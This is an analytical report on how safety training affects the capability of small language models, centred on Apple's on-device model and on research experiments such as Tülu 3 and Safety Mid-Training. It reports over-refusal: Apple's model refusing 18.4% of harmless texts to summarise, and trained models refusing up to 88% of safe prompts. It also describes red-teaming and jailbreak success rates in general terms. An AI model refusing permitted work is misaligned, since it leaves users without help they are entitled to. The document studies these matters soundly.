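Apple builds a language model of about 3 billion parameters into its phones, tablets and computers to summarise messages, rewrite text and power other Apple Intelligence features. Unlike Phi, Gemma or Qwen, the model has no public weights, but Apple has described three generations of it, in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Only the 2024 description gives a rate of harmful answers. Apple has also published how many points the model lost when engineers compressed it to fit on a phone, but has never published the equivalent figure for safety training.

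### Safety in the training mix

*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2024) describes the first version, AFM-on-device (AFM stands for Apple Foundation Model), and a larger model that runs on Apple's servers. Apple began post-training with supervised fine-tuning, then used reinforcement learning from human feedback. For the reinforcement learning, people chose the better of two answers and graded each for truthfulness, length, harmlessness and how well it followed the instructions. Apple trained its reward model on both the choices and the grades.

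Apple acknowledges a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. To manage it, the developers trained and tested safety together with many other tasks, not in a separate stage. As with Phi-3, there was therefore no version that lacked only the safety training. Over 10% of the training data was adversarial or dealt with safety or sensitive topics, a share similar to Tülu 3's. The on-device model also learned from more than a million answers produced by a "committee" of Apple's best models, so it may have picked up refusals from them too.

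Apple did run experiments of a kind that could measure a safety tax. To choose the fine-tuning mix, the developers raised and lowered the share of one data component at a time, trained a model on each mix and compared the benchmark scores. If *w* is a component's usual share, Δ is the change and Φ is the benchmark score, two such runs give a slope:

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\Phi(w+\Delta) - \Phi(w-\Delta)}{2\Delta}$$

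A negative slope for the safety data would mean that adding slightly more of it lowers the score. The slope would show whether there was a loss, but not the full loss compared with a model that had no safety data, because the effect may not be proportional to the data's share. Apple writes that it ran such experiments extensively and used them to remove the least useful data. It doesn't publish the slopes or say whether safety data was a separate component.

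Apple also describes its red-teaming without giving results. It doesn't say how many rounds it ran or report a figure comparable to Microsoft's 75% reduction. Each tester received a category of harm and a method of attack, such as persuasion, slang or a jailbreak, and wrote a prompt to elicit that kind of content. If the model didn't produce it, the tester could continue for a fixed number of turns, then rated how harmful the answer was. Automated attacks supplemented the human ones. Apple used the findings to write policies, build safety tests and help decide whether a model was ready to ship. It notes that automated attacks can also serve directly as training data.

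### Scores before and after post-training

In Apple's 2024 report, the on-device model's score rose from 40.0 to 64.0 on GSM8K and from 15.5 to 26.1 on MATH between the base and instruct versions. Both versions received the same number of worked examples, which makes this comparison fairer than most of those for Gemma 3 or Llama 3.2. However, Apple warns that the base scores come from an internal test program and shouldn't be compared with other published results, and it isn't clear that the instruct scores come from the same program. Post-training also included a large amount of synthetic maths data, so the gains could easily hide a loss from the safety data.

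The report also has a table of results by training stage, but it covers only pre-training. Between the first and last of three stages, the GSM8K score rose from 27.5 to 40.0, while the score on TriviaQA, the test of factual knowledge, fell from 42.5 to 38.1. Apple was evidently willing to publish that loss. A few more columns, for the model after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning, would have covered the stages that contained safety data.

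### A low harm rate in 2024

To test safety, Apple had human graders judge answers to more than a thousand adversarial prompts about harmful content, sensitive topics and factual accuracy. This table sets the resulting violation rates beside the XSTest refusal rates that Microsoft measured for four of the same rivals, although the exact versions may differ:

| Model | Violation rate (Apple) | Unsafe prompts refused (Microsoft) | Safe prompts refused (Microsoft) |
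|---|---|---|---|
| AFM-on-device | 7.5% | – | – |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Gemma 2B | 13.9% | – | – |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B | 21.8% | 81.5% | 2.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | 24.4% | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.3% | 4.0% | 0.8% |

Apple's AFM-on-device had by far the lowest violation rate. Among the four rivals that both companies tested, the models that refused more of Microsoft's unsafe prompts also had fewer violations in Apple's test, so a low violation rate probably depends a good deal on how readily a model refuses. But it is little evidence of how often a model refuses safe prompts. Phi-3-mini refused almost ten times as many of them as Llama, though the two had similar violation rates. Apple doesn't report how often AFM-on-device refuses harmless requests, so it could resemble either model.

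The test may also have favoured Apple's model, because the graders applied Apple's safety policy, which the model had been trained to follow. But Apple also removed prompts that successive versions of its model had consistently answered safely, which made the test harder for its own model than for the others.

Graders also compared the models' answers to the safety prompts side by side. They preferred AFM-on-device on 42.9% to 70.6% of prompts, depending on the rival, and the rival on 6.2% to 15.6%, with the rest tied. On 1,393 general prompts, its lead was much smaller, and one of the five rivals beat it. Apple says graders judged which answer to the safety prompts was safer and more helpful, so a blunt refusal could lose to a safe answer that gave some help. The safety results are therefore modest evidence that the model didn't refuse everything, but they don't measure over-refusal.

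In a web article on the same models, Apple (2024) concedes that its safety benchmark has limits. It also reports one result for a finished feature, summarisation, which uses an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that adapts the model to a task. The summarisation adapter avoided amplifying sensitive content in over 99% of adversarial examples. Apple doesn't report how the adapter's safety data affected the quality of ordinary summaries.

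### 2025: benchmark scores without safety scores

The second generation added image input and more languages. Apple (2025), in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models: Tech Report 2025*, compares it with four other small models on MMLU, its multilingual version MMMLU, and the multilingual maths test MGSM:

| Model | MMLU | MMMLU | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.10 | 66.52 | 82.97 |
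| Gemma 3n E4B | 57.84 | 50.93 | 77.77 |
| AFM on-device | 67.85 | 60.60 | 74.91 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.81 | 56.71 | 74.74 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 66.37 | 56.53 | 64.80 |

Apple's model does well for its size, though Qwen3-4B is clearly ahead. The text of the report puts Apple's model ahead of Gemma 3n on MGSM, but the table contradicts this. Apple used the instruction-tuned versions of the other companies' models and gives no separate scores for its own base model, so readers can no longer make even the limited comparison that was possible in 2024.

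The scores also depend on who runs the test. Apple measured 62.8 on MMLU for Gemma 3 4B, while Google reported 58.1 for the same model. For Apple's larger server model, the outside study *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) reports noticeably lower scores than Apple's when the prompt contained five worked examples, and closer agreement when the model reasoned step by step without examples. Apple hadn't said which method it used in 2025.

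Apple describes a broad safety evaluation but gives no results. Human and automated graders assessed the model on tasks such as summarising, answering questions and brainstorming about sensitive material, and Apple compared it with other companies' models. Red teams tested the finished features in each region. While developers worked on fixes for newly found risks, they could add terms to an "overrides list" that triggers special handling, such as a warning when a prompt contains a slur. The report gives no figure comparable to the previous year's 7.5% violation rate, so readers can't tell whether the new model was safer than its predecessor.

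Apple's developers again experimented with the data mix, this time to keep the model "helpful, honest, and responsible", and again published no results. They did publish results for a new method of choosing text prompts for reinforcement learning, which led to gains of 7% on GPQA, 5% on a set of MATH problems and 4% on Arena Hard over the previous prompts. Measuring the effect of the safety prompts would have required the same kind of comparison.

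### The cost of compression

A parameter normally takes up 16 bits of memory. In the 2025 model, Apple reduced this to 2 bits for most parameters, which leaves only four possible values before scaling. To limit the damage, the developers trained the model with simulated rounding, so that it learned to work with coarse values, and then trained an adapter to recover some of the lost quality. Apple gives these scores before and after the whole procedure, with the server model's milder compression for comparison:

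| Model | Bits per parameter | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-device, before | 16 | 67.8 | 85.1 |
| On-device, after | 2 | 64.4 | 82.3 |
| Server, before | 16 | 80.0 | 89.1 |
| Server, after | 3.6 | 79.2 | 90.2 |

Compression lowered the on-device model's score by 3.4 points on MMLU and 2.8 on IFEval. App developers can weigh that loss against a model that takes up roughly an eighth of the memory. The loss also matters for Apple's comparison with its rivals, because the MMLU score of 67.85 is for the uncompressed model. The compressed version scores 64.4, below Apple's result for Qwen-2.5-3B.

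Apple had done something similar in 2024, when it compressed the model to 3.7 bits per parameter. According to the report, the compressed model kept 91.3% of its GSM8K score, and an adapter recovered part of the loss, raising this to 96.0%.

Apple's published figures disagree, however, on how compression affected MMLU. In a web article on the 2025 models, Apple (2025) reports that compression raised the on-device model's MMLU score by 1.5% and lowered its MGSM score by about 4.6%, whereas the technical report shows a drop in MMLU. Apple updated the article's charts when the report came out but may have left the sentence with these figures unchanged, in which case they describe an earlier version of the model. If so, the effect of compression on MMLU changed sign between two versions a few weeks apart. A safety tax of two or three points could be just as unstable, which is a reason to repeat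 the measurement and publish it for each release.

Apple has a reasonable excuse for measuring the cost of compression but not the cost of safety. It needed the uncompressed model to make the compressed one, so it already had both versions, whereas a model without safety data would have been useful only for measurement. But the compressed model also took extra training, with the same stages as the original's but fewer steps. And the mixture experiments must have left Apple with many models that differed only in their data.

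Neither compression table has a safety score. In 2024, Apple measured its violation rates on the uncompressed model, so the 7.5% rate may not hold for the version on phones. Apple's documents include no data that would show whether compression made that version refuse more often or less often.

### 2026: progress without a figure

In June 2026 Apple announced a third generation of its models, which it built in collaboration with Google. AFM 3 Core is the new 3-billion-parameter model. A second on-device model, AFM 3 Core Advanced, has 20 billion parameters but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time.

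Human graders preferred AFM 3 Core's answers on 45.6% of general text prompts and its predecessor's on 23.3%, with about 31% undecided. Apple lists following instructions, truthfulness and presentation among the qualities the graders assessed, but not harmlessness. The model could therefore have become less safe, or worse in a narrower area such as maths, and still have been preferred overall. The announcement gives no standard benchmark scores for the model.

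Apple covers safety in a single paragraph. It mentions safety training in several languages, filters for each language and red-teaming with native speakers, then writes that its latest models "show significant progress" in alignment with its principles for responsible AI. It doesn't define a measure of progress or name a baseline. Graders were already comparing the new model with the old one on text and images, so comparing them on the 2024 safety prompts too would have quantified the claim.

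Apple promised a technical report with updated benchmarks "later this summer" but doesn't appear to have published one by early December. In late October, *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) still found that Apple's account of the Core Advanced model fitted into three sentences.

### Filters around the model

Outsiders can test Apple's models only through Apple's software. Since 2025, app developers have been able to prompt the on-device model through a programming interface called the Foundation Models framework. Simon notes that in macOS 27 any script can query the newer Core Advanced model, but that Apple's licence forbids reverse engineering.

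Apple builds guardrails into the framework. These are separate filters that screen what goes into the model and what comes out. A request can therefore fail at three points: the first filter can block it, the model can refuse it, or the second filter can block the answer. If *a*, *m* and *b* are the shares of requests stopped at each of these points, counting only those that get that far, the tester sees a total refusal rate of

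$$R = 1 - (1-a)(1-m)(1-b)$$

A measured rate of 20% could come from the model alone, the filters alone or both. The user sees no difference, but only the model's own refusals are relevant to a safety tax, because filters don't change the model.

The filters also lower the harmful-response rate, so the system may look safe even if the model inside it is not. They could lower a benchmark score by blocking, for example, a medical question that the model would have answered correctly, and a tester might mistake this for lost knowledge. Separating the filters' effects from the model's behavior would require running the same prompts with the filters off. Apple may be able to do that but hasn't published such a test.

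### An outside audit

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) is the most detailed outside test. It tested the general-purpose model available to app developers, running on an ordinary laptop, and gave the same prompts to three open models of similar size. The prompts included 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about things that don't exist, and 310 harmless texts to summarise, including emails and news.

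| Measure | Apple | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises answered with confidence | 69.1% | 26.4% | 12.7% | 7.3% |
| Harmless texts it refused to summarise | 18.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Summaries faithful to the text | 86.2% | 81.3% | 74.3% | 68.1% |

Apple's model wrote the most faithful summaries but refused to summarize 57 of the 310 harmless texts. The other three models refused none, even though one of them, Llama 3.2 3B, refused 15.6% of the safe XSTest prompts in Microsoft's test.

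Pandey and colleagues tested whether a strict setting was to blame by switching on a more permissive guardrail mode that Apple offers developers. The result changed for only one of 304 texts. This suggests that the model itself was refusing, or that the permissive mode left the responsible filter in place. That inference assumes the mode applies to the structured output format that the audit used by default. The audit can't show how much of the 18.4% came from training.

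The result for false premises needs more caution because a program searched each answer for phrases that declined the question or challenged its premise, and it could have missed a correction in unusual wording. The audit counted an answer as confident if the model rated its own confidence at 80 or more out of 100, but Apple's model gave ratings near 99 almost regardless of whether it was right, so this condition excluded very few answers. Apple also says it didn't design the model as a chatbot for general knowledge. That is a fair defence on trivia, but not on summaries, which Apple names as one of the model's strengths.

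Pandey and colleagues didn't record the version of the operating system or the model, so the August 2026 audit could describe the 2025 generation or a test release of the next one. The figures also don't apply to Apple's own summaries of emails and notifications, which rely on an adapter that outside developers can't use.

The audit does measure how one safeguard affects the model's answers. The researchers asked the model each question five times and withheld the answer if the five attempts disagreed too much. On 103 factual questions, confident wrong answers fell from 59 (57.3%) to 5 (4.9%), and correct answers fell from 44 to 24. The model answered only 28.2% of the questions, but its accuracy on those it answered rose from 42.7% to 82.8%. Like Phi-4's training to admit ignorance, the safeguard removed most of the errors but also many correct answers.

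Outsiders could measure a safety tax on Apple's model in a similar way, even without access to its original training, because Apple gives developers a toolkit for training their own adapters. A researcher could train two adapters on the same general data, add safety examples to only one, and compare the scores. The filters would be the same for both. The result would cover only safety training on top of Apple's own, as in Alibaba's experiment with Qwen3-4B. Each adapter works with only one version of the model, so the researcher would have to repeat the work after every update.

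## Experiments that isolate the effect of safety training

None of the six companies has published capability scores for a model with and without the safety data in its original post-training. The comparison is practical, since the Allen Institute for AI made it for Tülu 3 in 2024. Academic groups have since run related experiments on models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Capability hardly changed when safety data was a modest part of a broad training mix, but training a finished assistant on refusals alone lowered its scores by several points, mainly in following instructions.

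### Tülu 3 with and without safety data

Lambert and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on their full data mix, then repeated the run without the safety datasets, which made up about 12% of the mix. In the results below, PopQA tests factual recall, BigBench Hard tests many kinds of reasoning, and AlpacaEval 2 compares answers to open-ended requests.

| Benchmark | With safety data | Without safety data | Difference |
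|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.1 | 62.0 | +0.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 45.5 | +1.3 |
| PopQA | 29.3 | 29.5 | −0.2 |
| BigBench Hard | 67.9 | 68.3 | −0.4 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | 84.5 | +1.7 |
| HumanEval+ | 81.4 | 79.6 | +1.8 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 76.9 | −0.7 |
| DROP | 61.3 | 59.4 | +1.9 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 32.6 | −1.1 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 71.0 | +1.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 12.4 | 0 |
| **Average of these eleven** | 57.1 | 56.5 | +0.6 |
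| **Safety (six tests)** | 93.1 | 74.7 | +18.4 |

The safety data raised the safety score by 18.4 points without lowering the average score on the other eleven benchmarks. The largest drop was 1.1 points, on MATH. The paper's overall average was 60.1 with the safety data and 58.0 without it, but this difference overstates the capability gain because the average includes safety as a twelfth benchmark. The safety score alone accounts for about 1.5 of the 2.1 points.

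Even the 0.6-point gain may not be real. Lambert and colleagues trained the full mix with five random seeds, which gave overall averages between 59.8 and 60.1, and kept the best run, which is the one in the table. The paper gives only one result for the mix without safety data. Choosing the best of five runs could explain about 0.2 points of the gain. The full mix also had more examples, and the researchers found that scores generally improved with more data.

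The experiment could have detected a serious loss, because scores fell by 12.1 points on GSM8K and 8.0 on MATH when the researchers removed the maths data instead.

The experiment has two important limits. First, the model without safety data was already about as safe as Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (safety scores of 74.7 and 75.2), probably because it had learned some refusals from the chat data, much of which contained answers by GPT-4. The experiment therefore measures how raising safety from an ordinary level to a very high one affects capability. Second, it covers only fine-tuning, although the DPO data also contained safety prompts.

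The table has no separate column for over-refusal. Lambert and colleagues write that contrastive prompts helped stop the model from refusing safe requests, but don't say how much.

The extra run needed little compute. Fine-tuning the 8B model took six hours on 32 GPUs, so a company that had already built its data mix could have produced this table in a day.

### Safety data in pre-training

Developers can also add safety data before post-training starts. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models with the SmolLM2 recipe on modified pretraining data. They scored web text from 0 (harmless) to 5 and had a language model rewrite the riskier passages to explain the dangers or the history. They turned the most harmful text into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and then into educational articles about why such requests are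 wrong.

The attack rates in this table come from a demanding test of whether models stay safe after ordinary further training. The researchers gave every model the same kind of instruction tuning, including safety examples, then fine-tuned it on GSM8K.

| Pre-training data | Average of nine capability benchmarks | GSM8K | TriviaQA | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.8 | 7.0 | 35.2 | 38.8% |
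| Safest text only | 42.7 | 5.7 | 34.6 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten text added | 43.5 | 7.7 | 33.0 | 33.6% |
| Refusals and moral education also added | 42.9 | 4.7 | 33.3 | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues conclude that the safety data didn't reduce general ability, and the averages of 42.8 and 42.9 support that conclusion. However, adding the refusals and moral education, the step that most resembles safety training, lowered the average by 0.6 points and the GSM8K score from 7.7 to 4.7, a drop of more than a third.

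The average is also an insensitive measure of lost capability here. These models scored between 27% and 29% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and about 20% on CommonsenseQA, where guessing gives 20%, so neither score could fall much. SmolLM2 itself, with the same number of parameters, scored 31.1 on GSM8K, so a better-trained model might have shown a larger loss.

The paper's main claim combines results from different versions of the model. It reports that the attack success rate fell from 38.8% to 8.4% with no loss of performance. But the 8.4% also depends on a special token that marked harmful text during pre-training, and the table of capability scores has no row for a model trained with that token. The version with a capability average of 42.9 has an attack success rate of 20.0%.

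The paper is inconsistent about over-refusal. Its introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness, but its results section reports no loss on 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful.

Since every model received safety examples in instruction tuning, the experiment measures the effect of safer pre-training data on top of ordinary safety training. It can't measure how much the ordinary training itself reduces capability.

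### Varying the share of unsafe prompts

*Safety Mid-Training* describes training the base versions of Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on safety data between pre-training and fine-tuning. For each of about 185,000 prompts, the base model wrote a short document on the task, the relevant facts and the likely consequences of answering, followed by a chain of reasoning and an answer. A larger Qwen model rejected poor examples, and the base model then trained on the rest, about 200 million tokens.

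The paper's most striking comparison follows a round of fine-tuning on general data with no safety examples. The figures average nine safety and nine capability benchmarks:

| Qwen3 model | Successful attacks, without mid-training | Successful attacks, with mid-training | Capability, without mid-training | Capability, with mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 30.3% | 12.5% | 51.1 | 62.3 |
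| 4B | 12.1% | 9.4% | 61.4 | 75.8 |
| 8B | 16.5% | 6.3% | 72.1 | 78.8 |

It would be wrong to read these as large negative safety taxes. About 77% of the mid-training prompts were harmless ones, including maths problems and general questions, so the mid-trained models had simply practised more. The choice of baseline matters as well. The 1.7B base model scored 51.1 when it learned from answers it had written itself, but 59.8 when it learned from answers by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Against that baseline, the capability gain shrinks from 11.2 points to 2.5. (The same baseline was much less safe, with 42.2% of attacks succeeding.)

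A less prominent experiment in the paper better isolates the effect of safety data. The researchers kept the amount of mid-training data for Qwen3-4B fixed, changed only the share of unsafe prompts, and tested the models without further fine-tuning. They measured capability as the average of GSM8K, MMLU and AlpacaEval (an earlier version of AlpacaEval 2), and over-refusal as the share of safe XSTest prompts that the model refused.

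| Unsafe share of prompts | Successful attacks | Over-refusal | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46.6% | 1.1% | 80.2 |
| 25% | 8.5% | 9.7% | 81.6 |
| 50% | 9.0% | 19.4% | 79.9 |
| 75% | 4.7% | 34.9% | 79.8 |
| 100% | 0.0% | 88.0% | 45.0 |

Between 0% and 75%, capability barely changed. The researchers used at most 300 questions from each benchmark, so differences of one or two points could be due to chance. Over-refusal rose at every step, from about 1% of safe prompts to 35%. A developer who measured only GSM8K and MMLU scores would have had no reason to prefer the 25% model to the 75% model, although the 75% model refused more than three times as many harmless requests and was only slightly harder to attack.

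The collapse at 100% probably has two causes. The model wasn't trained on ordinary tasks at this setting, and it refuses 88% of safe prompts, so it may well refuse benchmark questions too. AlpacaEval fell from 80.3 at the 25% setting to 27.7, while GSM8K, whose word problems are plainly harmless, fell only from 90.3 to 71.7.

The same paper includes a test of ordinary safety fine-tuning without mid-training. The researchers fine-tuned each base model on about 10,000 examples that were either all general or all about safety. These are the results with answers written by Claude:

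| Qwen3 model | Successful attacks, general data | Successful attacks, safety data | Capability, general data | Capability, safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 42.2% | 10.6% | 59.8 | 61.5 |
| 4B | 33.5% | 32.5% | 70.0 | 72.9 |
| 8B | 27.1% | 11.6% | 77.8 | 77.7 |

Replacing every general example with a safety example reduced capability almost not at all. When the models learned from their own answers, the safety-only versions scored between 0.5 and 5.3 points higher on capability. A base model mostly needs to learn how to read a question, reason and state an answer, and it can apparently learn this about as well from safety examples. For the 4B model, though, the lack of a capability loss means little, because the safety data barely made it safer. The paper also gives no over-refusal rates for these versions, although the damage in the mid-training experiment showed up as over-refusal.

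All the main training runs in the paper took about 15 days on one workstation with four graphics cards, so the expense would be negligible for any of the six companies.

### Refusal training on a finished assistant

The losses are larger in Sun and colleagues' experiments on orthogonal gradient projection. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Meta and Alibaba had already post-trained. They trained each model further on 10,000 harmful requests, with refusals written by GPT-4o-mini as the correct answers. For DPO, they used the most unsafe answer from the original dataset as the rejected answer.

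StrongReject measures how well a model resists harmful requests disguised by two kinds of jailbreak, and a higher score is safer. The last column averages six other tests: MMLU, GPQA, IFEval, SimpleQA, a test of helpful and honest answers, and a test of robustness to misleading wording.

| Model and training | StrongReject | MMLU | IFEval | SimpleQA | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B Instruct** | 56.6 | 71.1 | 67.3 | 1.9 | 49.3 |
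| Fine-tuning | 97.3 | 70.0 | 57.1 | 0.7 | 47.0 |
| DPO | 97.7 | 66.2 | 41.2 | 0.3 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 99.9 | 69.0 | 43.3 | 0.3 | 43.1 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO, with projection | 94.5 | 70.0 | 57.7 | 3.3 | 47.9 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct** | 44.8 | 73.5 | 64.3 | 3.3 | 56.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 90.5 | 72.0 | 57.3 | 0.8 | 53.7 |
| DPO | 63.6 | 73.4 | 63.2 | 1.6 | 55.3 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 95.5 | 72.1 | 51.9 | 0.5 | 51.8 |
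| Fine-tuning, then DPO, with projection | 97.1 | 70.6 | 64.0 | 3.0 | 55.0 |

Plain safety training lowered the average in all six cases, by 1.7 to 9.0 points. MMLU mostly fell by one or two points. IFEval fell the most, including a 26-point drop for Llama after DPO. SimpleQA also fell sharply in relative terms. As with Phi-4, some of that drop could come from the model declining questions it would otherwise have guessed at, but the paper doesn't separate refusals from wrong answers.

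Smaller models did not consistently lose more capability. After the same fine-tuning, IFEval scores fell by 5.4 points for Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, 3.3 points with 3 billion and 7.0 points with 7 billion. But the smallest model started at only 22.6 points, so it lost nearly a quarter of its score.

The proposed remedy changes each training step. Sun and colleagues take 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones, and calculate the directions in which the model's parameters would move if it trained on them. They then remove those directions from the safety update:

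$$\tilde{g} = g - U U^{\top} g$$

Here *g* is the gradient from the safety data, the columns of *U* are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two protected directions, and g̃ is the gradient that training actually uses. For a small enough step, the update no longer affects the model's loss on the protected examples. The researchers recalculate *U* regularly because the directions shift as the model changes.

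Projection recovered much of the lost capability. With both training steps, it reduced the drop in the six-test average from 6.3 points to 1.4 for Llama and from 5.1 to 1.9 for Qwen. In exchange, Llama became somewhat less safe, while Qwen scored slightly higher on StrongReject but lower on MMLU.

The paper's summary measure is much less reliable than its table. Sun and colleagues report that projection raised Qwen's "average gain" from 33.98% to 42.74%. This figure is the mean percentage change across ten benchmarks, so a tiny absolute change has a large effect on it when the starting score is low. The rise in the SimpleQA score from 0.5 to 3.0 accounts for about 7.5 of the 8.8 percentage points of improvement.

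It isn't clear how much of the baseline's loss comes from safety content. When the researchers mixed 10,000 general examples into the fine-tuning data, the six-test average fell further, from 53.7 to 52.0 for Qwen and from 47.0 to 46.5 for Llama. The general examples should have helped if the refusals were the whole problem. Further fine-tuning may have damaged the companies' post-training whatever the examples were about, especially if the new answers were worse than those the models had learned from. The main results don't include a run on general data alone, which would have tested this.

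The DPO results are more consistent with a real trade-off. Adding general data to the DPO training raised Llama's average on the six tests to 50.0, slightly above its starting point, but its StrongReject score returned almost to its level before safety training.

None of these figures measures over-refusal, because Sun and colleagues used only the unsafe half of XSTest and counted every refusal as a success. The training data consisted of 10,000 refusals and included no harmless requests that merely looked dangerous, so the models may well have refused far more safe prompts than before.

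### Why the losses differ

The Tülu 3 and projection experiments are useful to compare because both used versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Fine-tuning on Sun and colleagues' 10,000 refusals lowered the IFEval score by 10.2 points. Tülu 3 used about eleven times as many safety examples, yet its IFEval score was 1.8 points higher with them than without them. The number of safety examples therefore can't explain the difference.

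The proportion of safety data in the training mix probably explains part of this result. Lambert and colleagues used about seven ordinary examples for every safety example, so the model continued to train on maths, coding and instructions while it learned to refuse. The mid-training results suggest that the proportion of safety data can be much higher before benchmark scores fall, as long as some ordinary data remains, although over-refusal starts rising at a far lower proportion.

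The effect of safety training also depends on the starting model. A base model follows instructions poorly, so almost any well-written examples improve it. An instruction-tuned model has already learned that skill and can lose it. This would explain why training on safety data alone did no harm to the Qwen3 base models but hurt both instruction-tuned models. Alibaba's own experiment with a safety reward also started from an instruction-tuned model, Qwen3-4B, and produced some losses.

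The capability loss also depends on how much the training changes the model's behaviour. After training on the same DPO data, Llama lost 9.0 capability points and Qwen only 1.7, but Llama's StrongReject score rose by 41 points and Qwen's by 19. A small capability loss may mean only that the safety training had little effect.

The researchers' incentives are another reason for some suspicion. Those who propose a remedy have a reason to show that the ordinary method reduces capability, and little reason to spend weeks improving that method. This applies to both *Safety Mid-Training* and Sun and colleagues' paper. It needn't involve dishonesty, and both papers print enough detail for a reader to find the stronger baselines and the unusual summary measure. Lambert and colleagues had the opposite incentive, because their recipe included safety data and they would have been happy to find that the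 data did no harm. Their result is more persuasive because the full table shows the losses as well as the gains.

### How close these recipes are to the companies' own

Tülu 3 most closely matches how most of the companies train their models. Its training mix is large and varied, it combines fine-tuning with preference data, and Lambert and colleagues, like Apple and Microsoft, blended the safety examples with the other data. For models trained this way, a reasonable first guess is that safety fine-tuning barely lowers scores on standard benchmarks.

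This is only a guess, because the companies do several things that none of these experiments reproduces. Small losses in capability could accumulate over the rounds of Microsoft's break-fix cycle. Meta used a larger share of safety data for its smaller Llama 3 models. It also included borderline prompts, which should lead to less over-refusal than Sun and colleagues' refusals-only data.

Sun and colleagues' set-up is more relevant to a developer who does safety training last. Meta did this with MobileLLM-Pro and acknowledged a loss in capability, but didn't publish its size. The projection experiments suggest that the loss would appear mainly on IFEval and less on MMLU.

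## What goes wrong when outsiders infer the tax from published scores

Outsiders usually have to estimate a released model's safety tax from scores that the developer published for other reasons. Five problems can distort the estimate. Some make the tax look too small and others make it look too large, so no simple correction exists.

### Candidates that never reach the public

Developers train many candidates and release one. A candidate that became safe at the expense of its maths score stays inside the company.

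As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer trains five candidate models on different mixes of safety data and compares each with a model that had the same post-training without the safety data. The developer will release a candidate only if it handles at least 90% of harmful prompts safely and loses no more than 2 points of capability.

| Candidate (invented example) | Harmful prompts handled safely | Capability loss (points) | Passes both checks |
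|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 0.5 | No |
| B | 91% | 1.0 | Yes |
| C | 93% | 3.0 | No |
| D | 96% | 4.5 | No |
| E | 97% | 6.0 | No |

The developer releases B, which lost 1 point. The average loss is 3.0 points across all five candidates and 3.6 across the four that were safe enough. B's published score is accurate for B, but treating it as typical understates the tax. Another team that applies similar safety training once, without the budget for five attempts, should expect a loss nearer 3.6 points. If the developer instead released its safest candidate, E, which lost twice the average, outsiders would overestimate the tax.

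Selection can also distort the figure for the released model itself. Benchmark scores contain some luck, and a developer that picks the smallest measured loss will tend to pick a candidate that was lucky on the test. If all five candidates had the same true loss *L*, and each measurement had an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, the smallest measured loss would on average be

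$$L - 1.16\,\sigma$$

With an error of one point, a true loss of 2 points would look like a loss of about 0.8. Retesting the chosen model on fresh questions removes this bias.

Academic papers are subject to selection bias too. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, notes that successful attacks and large effects are attractive to publish, while developers may emphasise the defences they evaluated and leave out attacks they never ran. The same probably applies to the safety tax, so averaging academic papers with company reports would still give a biased figure.

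### Benchmarks that miss the loss

A model can score well on a knowledge test despite losses elsewhere, such as the over-refusal measured in *Safety Mid-Training* or SmolLM3's weaker performance on long texts. Readers who rely on MMLU and GSM8K will therefore usually underestimate the tax.

Easy benchmarks can also hide a loss of capability. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation, meaning the best models' scores were bunched together. Many small models now solve around nine in ten GSM8K problems. Such a model could get somewhat worse at hard problems and still solve nearly all of the easy ones.

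Safety benchmarks often have a similar gap. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a paper on how safety-trained models treat cybersecurity defenders, criticises current benchmarks for measuring only whether models refuse harmful requests. It proposes that developers also report how often a model refuses legitimate, authorised work and how much those refusals hurt the user's task.

A poor choice of benchmark can also exaggerate the tax. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, Llama's score on IFEval dropped 26 points. That figure is accurate for instruction following, but quoting it alone would be very misleading about knowledge.

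### Refusals scored as ignorance

Most scoring programs give no credit for a refusal or an "I don't know". Either response therefore looks like lost knowledge, and readers overestimate the loss. For example, Phi-4's SimpleQA score is lower partly because the model was trained to say when it doesn't know the answer.

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Veto*, provide another. They asked 26 models survey questions about attitudes in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa, and compared the answers with those of real respondents. An accuracy of 1 means the model's answer matched the national average, and 0 means it was as far away as the scale allowed. On 29 questions about sensitive subjects such as gender equality and religious tolerance, they followed the Allen Institute's OLMo-3 32B through post-training. The last column is the accuracy multiplied by the share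 of questions answered, so each refusal counts as zero.

| After this stage | Questions refused | Accuracy of answers given | Score with refusals as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 9.3% | 0.599 | 0.54 |
| DPO | 18.6% | 0.670 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 | 0.43 |

Between the last two stages, the combined score falls by 12 points, although the answers that the model gives are as accurate as before. (All three stages included much besides safety data, so the rise in refusals isn't purely an effect of safety training.)

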